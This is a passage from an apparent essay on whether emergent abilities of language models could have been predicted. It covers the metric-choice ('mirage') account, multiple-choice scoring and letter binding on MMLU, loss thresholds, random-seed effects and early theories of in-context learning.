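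Boaz Barak's essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly as her usual height passes one metre.

The derivation assumes that mistakes in different tokens are independent and that every token has the same chance of being wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are false, but they keep the formula because its curves look much like the published ones.

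### Three tests of the account

If the account is right, several things should follow, and Schaeffer and colleagues tested them in three ways.

First they collected new answers from the GPT-3 family on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. When they generated many more test questions, every model scored above chance even under exact match, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task. Longer answers lowered exact match roughly geometrically, as p^L implies.

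The result about length is the most informative of these, because the formula predicts how much harder a longer answer should be, and the measurements could have contradicted that prediction. The evidence that the curves are smooth is weaker. OpenAI offered only four models for this kind of testing, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, where the BIG-Bench score had begun to rise. We can't infer much about the shape of the curve from four points with a 26-fold gap in model size between the last two.

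Berti and colleagues also object that the edit-distance curves are irregular in places, and that the plots for the larger test sets use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. Both complaints are fair, but the second does not count against the explanation by choice of metric, because the formula implies a steep rise in exact match. The logarithmic axis is there to show that small models score above zero, since 0.03% would be invisible on an ordinary axis.

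Schaeffer and colleagues' second test used the published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if jumps come from the metrics rather than the models, they should cluster under particular metrics instead of appearing under every reasonable one. To find jumps automatically, they used an "emergence score", which is the difference between a model family's best and worst results divided by the typical change from one model to the next. Jumps appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. They also checked Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, where over 92% of the cases appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

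The 92% would be less impressive if most BIG-Bench tasks used these two metrics anyway, so it should be compared with how common they are. The automatic count depends on the cut-off, which was an emergence score of 100 according to Berti and colleagues. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but its emergence score is only 8.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues then changed the metric for LaMDA, whose outputs were public. They took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade and used the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option, so it reflects a change in that probability from 0.2 to 0.4, which would not affect multiple-choice grade.

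In the third test, the team tried to produce sudden abilities in networks that process images, where no one had reported any, by choosing a suitable metric. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. They got similar results by giving networks credit only when they classified every image in a group of handwritten characters correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump, but not that it did so in the case of arithmetic.

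Schaeffer and colleagues describe all these results as confirmed predictions. They were predictions in the sense that the account implied something about scores nobody had yet calculated, and the scores matched. Torricelli similarly worked out how high mercury would stand after he had explained the pump. But the language models in these tests already existed, and the only new models were small image networks. The researchers never used the arithmetic scores of small language models to forecast the score of a larger one. The account therefore explains the original jump only after the fact.

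The difference matters because people soon drew conclusions about future models. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes Schaeffer on artificial general intelligence: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Schaeffer's paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and says that language models may well have real ones.

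### The smooth curves were already known

A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had noted that exact match might make a gradual improvement look sudden. They checked this on six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped. They reasoned that if the loss on the right answers stayed flat while the score was flat, the small models were really not improving. The loss fell on all six tasks, which by this reasoning meant that the small models were improving in a way the score did not show.

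So by 2022 researchers had the main observation behind the metric-choice account, including for the arithmetic task. Wei and colleagues nevertheless wrote that it neither explained the jumps nor enabled them to predict the scale at which a jump would occur. They seem too pessimistic about explanation, since p^L does explain how a falling loss can leave exact match near zero and then raise it quickly. Their point about prediction is harder to answer, because predicting the scale requires knowing how the loss will continue, and on some tasks it did not continue smoothly. On three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, Wei and colleagues saw an "elbow" in the loss curve at the same point where the scores rose.

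The size of the elbow varied by task. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei describes the loss on the arithmetic task as slightly smoother than the score. On another task, converting text from the phonetic alphabet, he sees a large kink that would have been hard to predict. The metric-choice account assumes a smooth loss, so it fits the arithmetic task fairly well and the phonetic alphabet task poorly.

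Wei and colleagues also re-scored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. Berti and colleagues include the arithmetic task among these, and take the result as evidence that some jumps are real whatever the metric. But scores can still change abruptly under a metric that gives partial credit. BLEU, one of the metrics that Wei and colleagues used, counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words that an answer shares with a reference text, and multiplies the four results together, so the score is zero if no four-word sequence matches. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect answer of only three words therefore scores zero. In their simulations, BLEU fell steeply when the chance of a mistake per token rose from 5% to 10%. A jump under BLEU is thus weak evidence against the metric-choice account. An elbow in the loss is much stronger evidence,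 because the account assumes that the loss is smooth.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite scaling laws as grounds for expecting the loss on arithmetic to be smooth, but these laws describe the average loss over all kinds of text. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of test passages. They did this in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed on a high plateau, dropped over a short stretch and settled on a lower plateau. The drops came at different times for different tokens and added up to a power law. The same pattern appeared when they compared 60 models of different sizes instead of following one model through training.

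This removes the main reason to assume a smooth trend on arithmetic. The average loss over a whole task could still fall smoothly if the model learns some sums at one size and others at the next. But if all the sums depend on one skill, such as carrying a digit, their losses may drop together. A forecaster can only find out which will happen by measuring performance on the task itself, and measurements taken on a plateau may not show that a drop is coming.

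Whether a model learns a task can also depend on chance in training. In a 2026 experiment that Berti and colleagues describe, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on simple tasks, including addition with the digits in reverse order. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed. Near the size at which the ability appeared, they split into those that had learned the task and those that had failed. The share of models that succeeded rose smoothly with size, though the most common result changed abruptly. OpenAI trained one GPT-3 of each size, so its curve for arithmetic may partly reflect which runs happened to succeed. If large models behave like these small ones, a forecaster could give only a probability that a single run will succeed.

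*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, because researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples.

### Which metric would anyone have chosen beforehand?

Researchers also disagree about whether exact match is the right metric. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the paper's three authors, thinks it is too harsh. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates his view with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. Jason Wei replies that somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants only the exact answer, 38. He sees little use in partial credit for 37 and thinks any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary.

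Token edit distance gives odd results as a measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues note that a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong, though it is out by 7,000. So a falling edit distance is doubtful evidence that a model is learning to add in any sense a user would care about.

None of this is decisive for forecasting, though, because a metric can help predict results even if nobody cares about it for its own sake. Edit distance or the loss would be useful if one could measure it on small models, extend the trend and calculate exact match from the result. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute of this kind would be very significant, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use one to predict exact match or multiple-choice scores.

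In a discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that anybody can find a metric that smooths out a known jump, and asked which metric people should have chosen "without the benefit of hindsight". Researchers had settled on accuracy before they knew how the scores would look, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance for arithmetic and the Brier score for multiple choice after the jumps were known. Another commenter answered that partial credit for nearly correct answers is a natural idea that someone could easily have had beforehand. He predicted that progress on most benchmarks would continue to look gradual if researchers kept using the same two metrics. More than two years after the paper, the first commenter asked what anyone had successfully predicted with the metrics since then.

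A prediction like the second commenter's would settle the matter, because it fixes the metrics in advance. Without such a commitment, the metric-choice account is very hard to refute, because whenever a jump remains under one smooth metric, a defender can look for another. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related criticism to Quanta Magazine. She said the paper doesn't show which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and in that sense she considers the abilities still unpredictable.

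The choice of metric is fairly easy for arithmetic, because the answer is a short string of digits and the correct ones can be counted. Barak worries about harder tasks. To solve a long reasoning problem, a model has to get many steps right, and one mistake can ruin everything that follows. The probability of success then behaves like p^L, with steps in place of tokens. But to use the formula, a forecaster has to know what the steps are, and Barak points out that we often can't divide a task into simpler, predictable parts until we have solved it. He concludes that even someone who could predict a model's loss exactly might not know which tasks it would solve beyond those that a model with a tenth of the compute already solves.

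### A Korean test with known steps

In one case researchers did know the steps. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, wrote a program that generates questions about Korean culture, each with a worked solution. Half the questions are about dates. In one of them, a person's birthday was two days before a given public holiday in 1993, and the model has to give the lunar calendar date three days after the birthday. To do this, it has to recall the date of the holiday, count back, count forward and convert the result from the solar to the lunar calendar. The other half describe how several people address each other, and the model has to work out their ages from this and then name someone's zodiac animal.

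Son and colleagues tested 20 models on 50 questions of each kind. Scores were near zero below a threshold of training compute and rose sharply above it. They put the threshold at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but this seems too high. They say the rise began with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Their own formula for training compute, 6ND, gives only about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for that model.

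They used another model, GPT-4o, to compare each answer with the worked solution and note the first wrong step. Then they left out the five best models, fitted a straight line to the other models' scores at each step, and extended the lines to those five. The lines accurately predicted the best models' scores at every intermediate step, but at the last step these models did far better than predicted.

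Son and colleagues suggest that the jump comes from errors accumulating over the steps. They suspect that every step would improve linearly if the questions were divided more finely. Their figures don't fit this very well. The judge recorded only the first mistake, so the score for a step appears to be the share of answers still correct at that point, which already reflects earlier errors. We can therefore work out how often a model got the last step right when it had made no earlier mistakes.

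On the date questions, 30% of Qwen2.5-72B's answers were still correct before the last step and 4% after it, so the model completed that step correctly in 2 of 15 cases. For DeepSeek-V3, the shares were 40% and 32%, or 16 of 20 cases. On the zodiac questions, EXAONE-3.5-32B completed the last step correctly in 1 of 11 cases and GPT-4o in 16 of 16. These numbers are small, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The stronger models were much better at the last step itself, which errors in the earlier steps cannot explain. It is not obvious why weaker models failed at the last step of the zodiac questions, since it is a simple division.

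A forecaster with the worked solutions, the weaker models' scores at every step and a smooth trend at all but one step would still have wrongly predicted that the best models would do badly. Dividing the last step further might reveal a smooth trend, as Son and colleagues expect. But if researchers may always divide a task further when a prediction fails, no result could count against the idea that the jump is a mirage.

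### What a forecaster would need to know

Take someone who accepts the metric-choice account and has only small models to work with. To forecast exact match on a larger model, they need to know three things:

- the task, so that they can write questions and measure small models on it;
- the metric and the length of the answers in tokens;
- the probability that small models give to the right tokens on this task, together with good reason to think that its trend will continue smoothly up to the size in question.

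Suppose a company has models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and their losses on five-token answers are 1.6 and 0.8 per token. By the formula, their exact-match rates are 0.03% and 1.8%, so both would seem unable to do the task on a short test. A model will get half the answers right when p reaches 0.87, which is a loss of 0.14. If the loss keeps halving each time the size triples, that will happen at about 48 billion parameters. If each further halving takes a fourfold increase in size, it will be at about 100 billion. A forecast like this gives a specific scale and can turn out to be wrong.

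All of these premises could have been available beforehand. For arithmetic, the tasks, the metric and the answer lengths were public. The loss of small LaMDA models on the task was falling while their scores stayed near zero, and anyone with access to the models could have measured the decline. Nobody could check in advance that the trend would continue. That is true of every extrapolation, including the scaling laws, but scaling laws have a record of successful forecasts.

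Whether the ability has to appear depends on the value the loss approaches as models grow. If the loss per token approaches zero, exact match on answers of any fixed length must approach 100%. If it levels off at 0.2, exact match on five-token answers never gets above 37%. It may be impossible to tell from small models which of these will happen.

Even a correct trend in average p is not quite enough to predict exact match, because the questions may differ in difficulty. Suppose p averages 0.8 and L is 5. If every question is equally hard, exact match is 33%. If p is 1 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the others, exact match is 54%. A forecaster should therefore calculate p^L for each question and average the results.

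The metric-choice account implies that the loss on the answers falls steadily as models get larger. If a model instead learned to add because a new mechanism formed inside it at a certain size, one would expect the loss to stay flat and then drop. On the arithmetic task, the loss was already falling before the score began to rise. This favours the metric-choice account, though the elbow suggests that this account may not be the whole explanation.

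For a task like addition, the account can be used to forecast the scale at which the score will rise if someone has measured the trend on that task. Without that measurement, it implies only that a flat score may be hiding progress. The formula also doesn't help with multiple-choice questions, because the answer is usually a single token and there is nothing to multiply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the jump on MMLU remained under two continuous metrics.

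## Multiple-choice tests, where smoother metrics did not restore prediction

On MMLU, a model's answer is a single letter, so under the metric-choice account, a jump in accuracy must occur because accuracy gives no credit for a rising probability of the right answer. But Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that smoother metrics did not make multiple-choice scores predictable, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Their team included all three researchers who had proposed the metric-choice account a year earlier.

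### The rise from chance

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and gave it to four sizes of GPT-3. Each prompt contained up to five solved questions and then a new one, with options labelled A to D. The model's answer was whichever of the four letters it gave the highest probability.

| GPT-3 parameters | MMLU score |
|---|---|
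| 2.7 billion | 25.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 24.9% |
| 13 billion | 26.0% |
| 175 billion | 43.9% |

Nobody could have predicted the last score from the other three. On older tests such as HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, small models already scored well above chance, and scores rose steadily with model size.

The same experiments suggested that size was not the only obstacle. UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%, higher than the largest GPT-3, which has 16 times as many parameters. Even a UnifiedQA model with 60 million parameters scored 29.3%.

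Experts underestimated progress on MMLU even after they knew about the jump. In 2021, forecasters predicted a score of 63.4% for June 2023, but DeepMind's Chinchilla had reached 67.6% by March 2022, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

### When a wrong option gains more than the right one

Testers turn a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score in three steps:

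1. They look up the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. They divide it by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
3. They take the option with the largest share as the model's answer and mark it right or wrong.

Forecasting the loss on the right answer is enough only for the first step, because the other two also depend on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right, but if one of them has 0.6, it gets the question wrong.

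The table shows how this can make a forecast wrong. Three imaginary models answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth as the options. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value, which is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne and Perth (each) | Loss on Canberra | Canberra's share | Brier score | Answer |
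|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 3.9 | 50% | 0.34 | Right |
| Medium | 4% | 10% | 1% | 3.2 | 25% | 0.96 | Wrong |
| Large | 30% | 12% | 1% | 1.2 | 68% | 0.18 | Right |

The loss on the right answer falls steadily from one model to the next. But the medium model has learned that the answer is probably a well-known Australian city, which raises Sydney's probability more than Canberra's, so it gets the question wrong. The Brier score is a smooth function of each option's share of the probability, but it also gets worse and then better.

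Schaeffer and colleagues measured how often real models behave like this. They tested five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters, including partly trained versions, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely each family's scores correlated with training compute. A correlation of 1 means more compute always came with a better score, and 0 means there was no such relationship.

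On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the team used the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Only about 40% did when the team used the right answer's share of the total probability of the listed options. Switching from this share to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

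This undermines one argument in the 2023 paper, which used the Brier score to remove jumps on multiple-choice tasks. A different metric can remove a jump from a plot without making the score easier to forecast, because it doesn't supply the missing information about the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over thousands of questions. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so a forecaster would have to know the probabilities on each question. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option. The wrong options' probabilities tended to rise with the right answer's, but they varied by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the right answer.

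The study measured correlations and did not forecast the scores of larger models. A benchmark's total score could also be easier to predict than results on its individual questions, and the paper cites evidence that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends. The study therefore explains why forecasting is difficult but does not show that it is impossible.

### A threshold in the loss

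In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues plotted test scores against a model's overall loss instead of its size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested each repeatedly during training on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On MMLU and three others, all three models scored no better than random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

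If this is right, anyone who knows the threshold can calculate the size at which a model will cross it. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss is roughly E + (N₀/N)^α, where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and N₀ is a constant. Setting this equal to the threshold, η, gives

N = N₀ / (η − E)^(1/α)

The threshold η is hard to find before any model has crossed it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on the four benchmarks. A forecaster with only these models would have had no reason to set η at 2.2. Once one model has crossed the threshold, forecasters can predict when others trained on the same data will cross it. The value is of little use for models with different training data or a different tokenizer, because their losses are not comparable.

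Du and colleagues also object to using the Brier score as evidence of gradual learning. Suppose one model always gives a probability of 1 to option A, and another always gives 0.25 to each of the four options. If each letter is right equally often, their average Brier scores are 1.5 and 0.75, where lower is better. The second model scores better even though neither model uses the question. A falling Brier score can therefore simply mean that models are becoming less overconfident.

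Du and colleagues applied this to the four BIG-Bench tasks in the 2023 paper whose jumps had disappeared under the Brier score. By their calculation, only the largest model did better than one that gave every option the same probability. The calculation assumes that the 2023 team divided the score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues infer because the smallest model's score on one task would otherwise be implausibly good.

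### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

To do well on MMLU, a model has to know the answer and give the matching letter. Testers can check its knowledge separately with the cloze format, which leaves out the list of options and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats during the training of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. For roughly the first 400 billion tokens, the model scored at chance when it had to choose a letter, but clearly above chance in the cloze format. Then its letter score rose and overtook its cloze score.

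Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged 25.9% when answering by letter and 37.5% in the cloze format. The team then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. When it answered by letter, both its accuracy and the probability it assigned to the right answer jumped at around 800 billion tokens.

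*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that requires almost no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours labelled A to D. An OLMo model went from near-chance accuracy to nearly 100% on such questions between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, while it was still doing badly on harder tests.

Researchers have also found part of the mechanism behind this skill. Wiegreffe and colleagues took pairs of prompts whose right answers had different letters and copied internal values from one to the other. In one OLMo model, they traced the choice of letter mainly to a single layer, and within it to one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) finds that models first choose an option and only later connect it to its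 letter.

This explains why a smoother metric doesn't reveal gradual progress on MMLU. Until a model connects the letters with the answers, the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D contain no information about its knowledge of the subject. Any metric calculated from them will stay flat, even if that knowledge is growing quickly.

But the letter format can't explain everything that Du and colleagues observed. They point out that RACE, a reading-comprehension test, used similar multiple-choice prompts, but its scores rose from the start. A benchmark of written mathematics problems, which has no answer options, had the same threshold as MMLU. They suspect that the four late benchmarks are harder. For MMLU, the evidence from the cloze format is still strong, because the comparison uses the same questions and models.

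### How sudden skills can produce a smooth loss

The quantization model shows how a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many abrupt steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. They also assume that these frequencies follow a power law, so the k-th skill is useful for a fraction of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1).

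Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and has a loss of b before the network learns that skill and a afterwards. Once the network has learned n skills, its average loss exceeds a by (b − a) times the combined frequency of all the skills it still lacks. Adding up those frequencies gives a total roughly proportional to n^−α, so

loss ≈ a + constant × n^−α

The loss is therefore a power law in the number of skills, n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, so the loss is also a power law in size.

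Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial tasks, some much more common in the training data than others. In each task, a network had to classify the sum of three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s as even or odd. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, and the average loss followed a power law. But they had built the dataset to satisfy their assumptions, so the result shows only that the mechanism can work.

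The evidence from language models is more mixed. For a few tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. They acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler assumption, and that some of the sharp drops might be due to the random seed, since they had only one model of each size. Wang and colleagues later found that the loss on typical tokens falls in steps, which supports the quantization model.

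The model also implies a way to forecast when a network will learn a skill, which is to divide the number of examples the network needs by the fraction of tokens for which the skill is useful. A skill that takes 1,000 examples and is useful for one token in 10 million should appear after about 10 billion tokens. For the letter format, a forecaster could try counting the multiple-choice questions in the training text. But no theory gives the number of examples a network needs, and finding it by experiment means waiting until some network has learned the skill.

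Frequency may not determine the order of learning either, because some skills depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes several rival accounts of this order, and evidence that language models learn the components of a task before the whole. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls over training. The quantization model has explained overall loss more successfully. For instance, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for models trained on limited text.

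### Two models of the same size can turn out differently

The hundreds of small networks that either learned reversed addition or failed, depending on their random seed, come from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained them on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. They also trained networks to count, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test.

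Exact-match scoring could have created this split between success and failure. The team also recorded the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes continuously as a network improves. The networks still formed two clusters, one with high loss and one with low loss.

In the addition experiment, every network failed until networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, when some abruptly began to succeed. The share of successful networks then rose gradually with size, so most single runs would have jumped only at some larger size. By choosing seeds, the team could produce either a sudden jump or an almost straight line from the same experiment.

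A gradual change in the probability that a model learns an ability can look like a jump in test scores. Suppose, for example, that a model scores 65% on a four-option test if it learns the ability and 25% if it doesn't.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Likeliest score of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5% | 27% | 25% |
| 3 billion | 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 10 billion | 45% | 43% | 25% |
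| 30 billion | 70% | 53% | 65% |
| 100 billion | 95% | 63% | 65% |

The average score rises steadily with model size. But a company that trains one model of each size has about a 68% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 25% to 65%, which could happen at any of the four larger sizes, depending on luck. In most other cases, the score will rise, fall and rise again.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random numbers. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. For each mixture they tried, they repeated this with 80 sets of random numbers, or 20 for some mixtures with the larger model.

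| Parameters | MMLU questions in the mixture | MMLU scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or above |

For the smaller model with 10% MMLU questions, the loss on the test answers also formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). With 5%, the loss formed clusters that did not appear in accuracy, the opposite of what the metric-choice account would suggest. The loss on the training data formed a single smooth cluster, so the split was specific to the test answers.

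However, a score near 0% is worse than guessing and means that a model failed to answer with a valid letter. The higher cluster begins at 25%, which a model could reach by choosing letters at random. The experiment therefore mainly shows that luck can decide whether a small model learns the answer format. GPT-3's scores rose from 25% to 43.9%, and it could not fail in this way because the testers considered only the four letters. The random numbers also replaced only part of a model that already had most of its training.

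Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and all ten stayed close to 25% when answering with letters. This does not refute Zhao and colleagues, who expect seeds to matter near the threshold, because these models were probably still well below it. Settling the question would require training many large models from scratch at about the size where the score begins to rise.

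### What someone could have predicted in 2020

If the outcome depends on the seed, the best available prediction for a single training run is a probability, much like a doctor's 25% for paresis. The difference is that researchers know the seed before training starts. In principle the seed largely determines the result, but the only known way to discover its effect is to train the model. In this respect it is like the sensitivity to ultraviolet radiation in Hempel's example.

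A forecaster could estimate the probability of success by training many small models and extending the trend in their success rate. This trend may well be smoother than the scores of single models, but it would not help below the minimum size, where every model fails. One large run also could not show whether a forecast of 70% was right, so people would have to compare many such forecasts with their results.

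All the explanations in this section appeared after GPT-3's MMLU score had jumped. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), Robinson and Wingate named the ability to connect options with their letters "symbol binding" and suggested that it might depend on model size. Michaud and colleagues published the quantization model in 2023, and the closest earlier theory they cite is from 2021. The work on wrong options, loss thresholds and random seeds came later still.

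Some of the premises were available earlier, though. Gu and colleagues recount that in 2020, before MMLU existed, OpenAI tested GPT-3 with the cloze format and got much better results. Anyone with access to the small GPT-3 models could have tried the same format on MMLU. The models would probably have scored above chance, since Pythia-6.7B, a later model of similar size, scored 37.7% this way.

From this, a forecaster could have predicted that scores with letters would rise well above 25% once a model learned to use the letters. They could also have roughly guessed how far, because Madaan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the two formats across 70 models. But they could not have said whether a model would need 20 billion parameters or 200 billion to learn to use the letters.

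## In-context learning

GPT-3 could benefit from the solved questions in its MMLU prompts only through in-context learning, the ability to use examples given in a prompt. If a user writes "sea = mer, dog = chien, bread =", a capable model will continue with "pain". Its parameters don't change, so the examples have no effect on the next prompt. Berti and colleagues point out that in-context learning can develop gradually. People call it emergent mainly because nobody trained the models to do it.

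### What people expected before GPT-3

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes in-context learning as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise." The paper is right that no one specifically trained for it, but the claim that no one anticipated it is too strong.

The idea of a network that learns how to learn goes back at least to the early 1990s. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, note that their method resembles one that Hochreiter and colleagues published in 2001. Both methods have an outer loop, in which training slowly adjusts the parameters, and an inner loop, in which the parameters are fixed and the network adapts through its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads a sequence. Researchers in this tradition usually trained networks on tasks chosen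 for the purpose. GPT-3 was trained only on ordinary text, and anyone predicting its in-context learning from the earlier work would still have had to foresee that ordinary text would be enough.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters. They speculated that a language model "with sufficient capacity" would start to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text, because this would help it predict the text. They had good reason to think so, since web pages contain many unintended demonstrations of tasks. For example, one page in their training data remarks that the word "perfume" sounds better in French and then gives "parfum". A model that can translate will predict "parfum" better than one that can't. More generally, a labelled exercise can be written as text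 that ends with the answer, so a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also predict the answers as well as possible. Radford and colleagues could not say whether training would come close to this ideal in practice.

GPT-2's results were mixed. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced "rudimentary" reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarisation without training for those tasks. On a reading test where people score 89, GPT-2 scored 55, which matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. For translation, Radford and colleagues put pairs of English and French sentences in the prompt, which is already in-context learning from examples. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French to English, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs. Even this surprised the researchers,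 because they had tried to remove all non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

A year later, Brown and colleagues argued that since loss improves smoothly with scale, in-context learning might also improve strongly. They trained GPT-3 to test this. GPT-2 had answered about 4% of a set of factual questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 29.9%. On a trivia test, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt. Across 42 benchmarks, larger models benefited more from examples. But when GPT-3 had to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it got only 51.4% right, and guessing would get 50%.

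A few people had predicted that the ability would appear and that it would grow with scale, but not how large a model would need to be to reach any particular score. The phrase "sufficient capacity" didn't specify a size, and the only way to find out what was sufficient was to train the model.

### Inferring a hidden task

A year before GPT-3, there was also a mathematical reason to expect in-context learning. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied networks trained to predict sequences from many sources without being told which source produced each sequence.

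Suppose that a network reads sequences of coin tosses. Before each sequence, someone secretly picks one of two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Before the first toss, the best prediction is a 50% chance of heads. After three heads in a row, the first coin is 729 times as likely as the second (0.9³ against 0.1³), and the best prediction is 89.9%. In general, the best prediction is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by how likely each one is given what has come so far:

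P(next | so far) = Σ P(task | so far) × P(next | task, so far)

Ortega and colleagues show that this formula also gives the lowest possible average loss. The network's parameters are the same whichever coin was picked, so it can reach this minimum only by inferring the coin from the sequence. Training to predict therefore pushes the network towards learning within the sequence, even though this is not an explicit goal of the training.

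The result depends on two conditions stated in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025): the network must be able to represent the best predictor, and training must reach it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) treats it as an open question whether networks meet these conditions or fall well short of the ideal. Both conditions depend on scale, and the theory doesn't specify how much is enough. A forecaster applying the theory to language in 2019 would also have had to assume that web pages behave like sequences from many different tasks.

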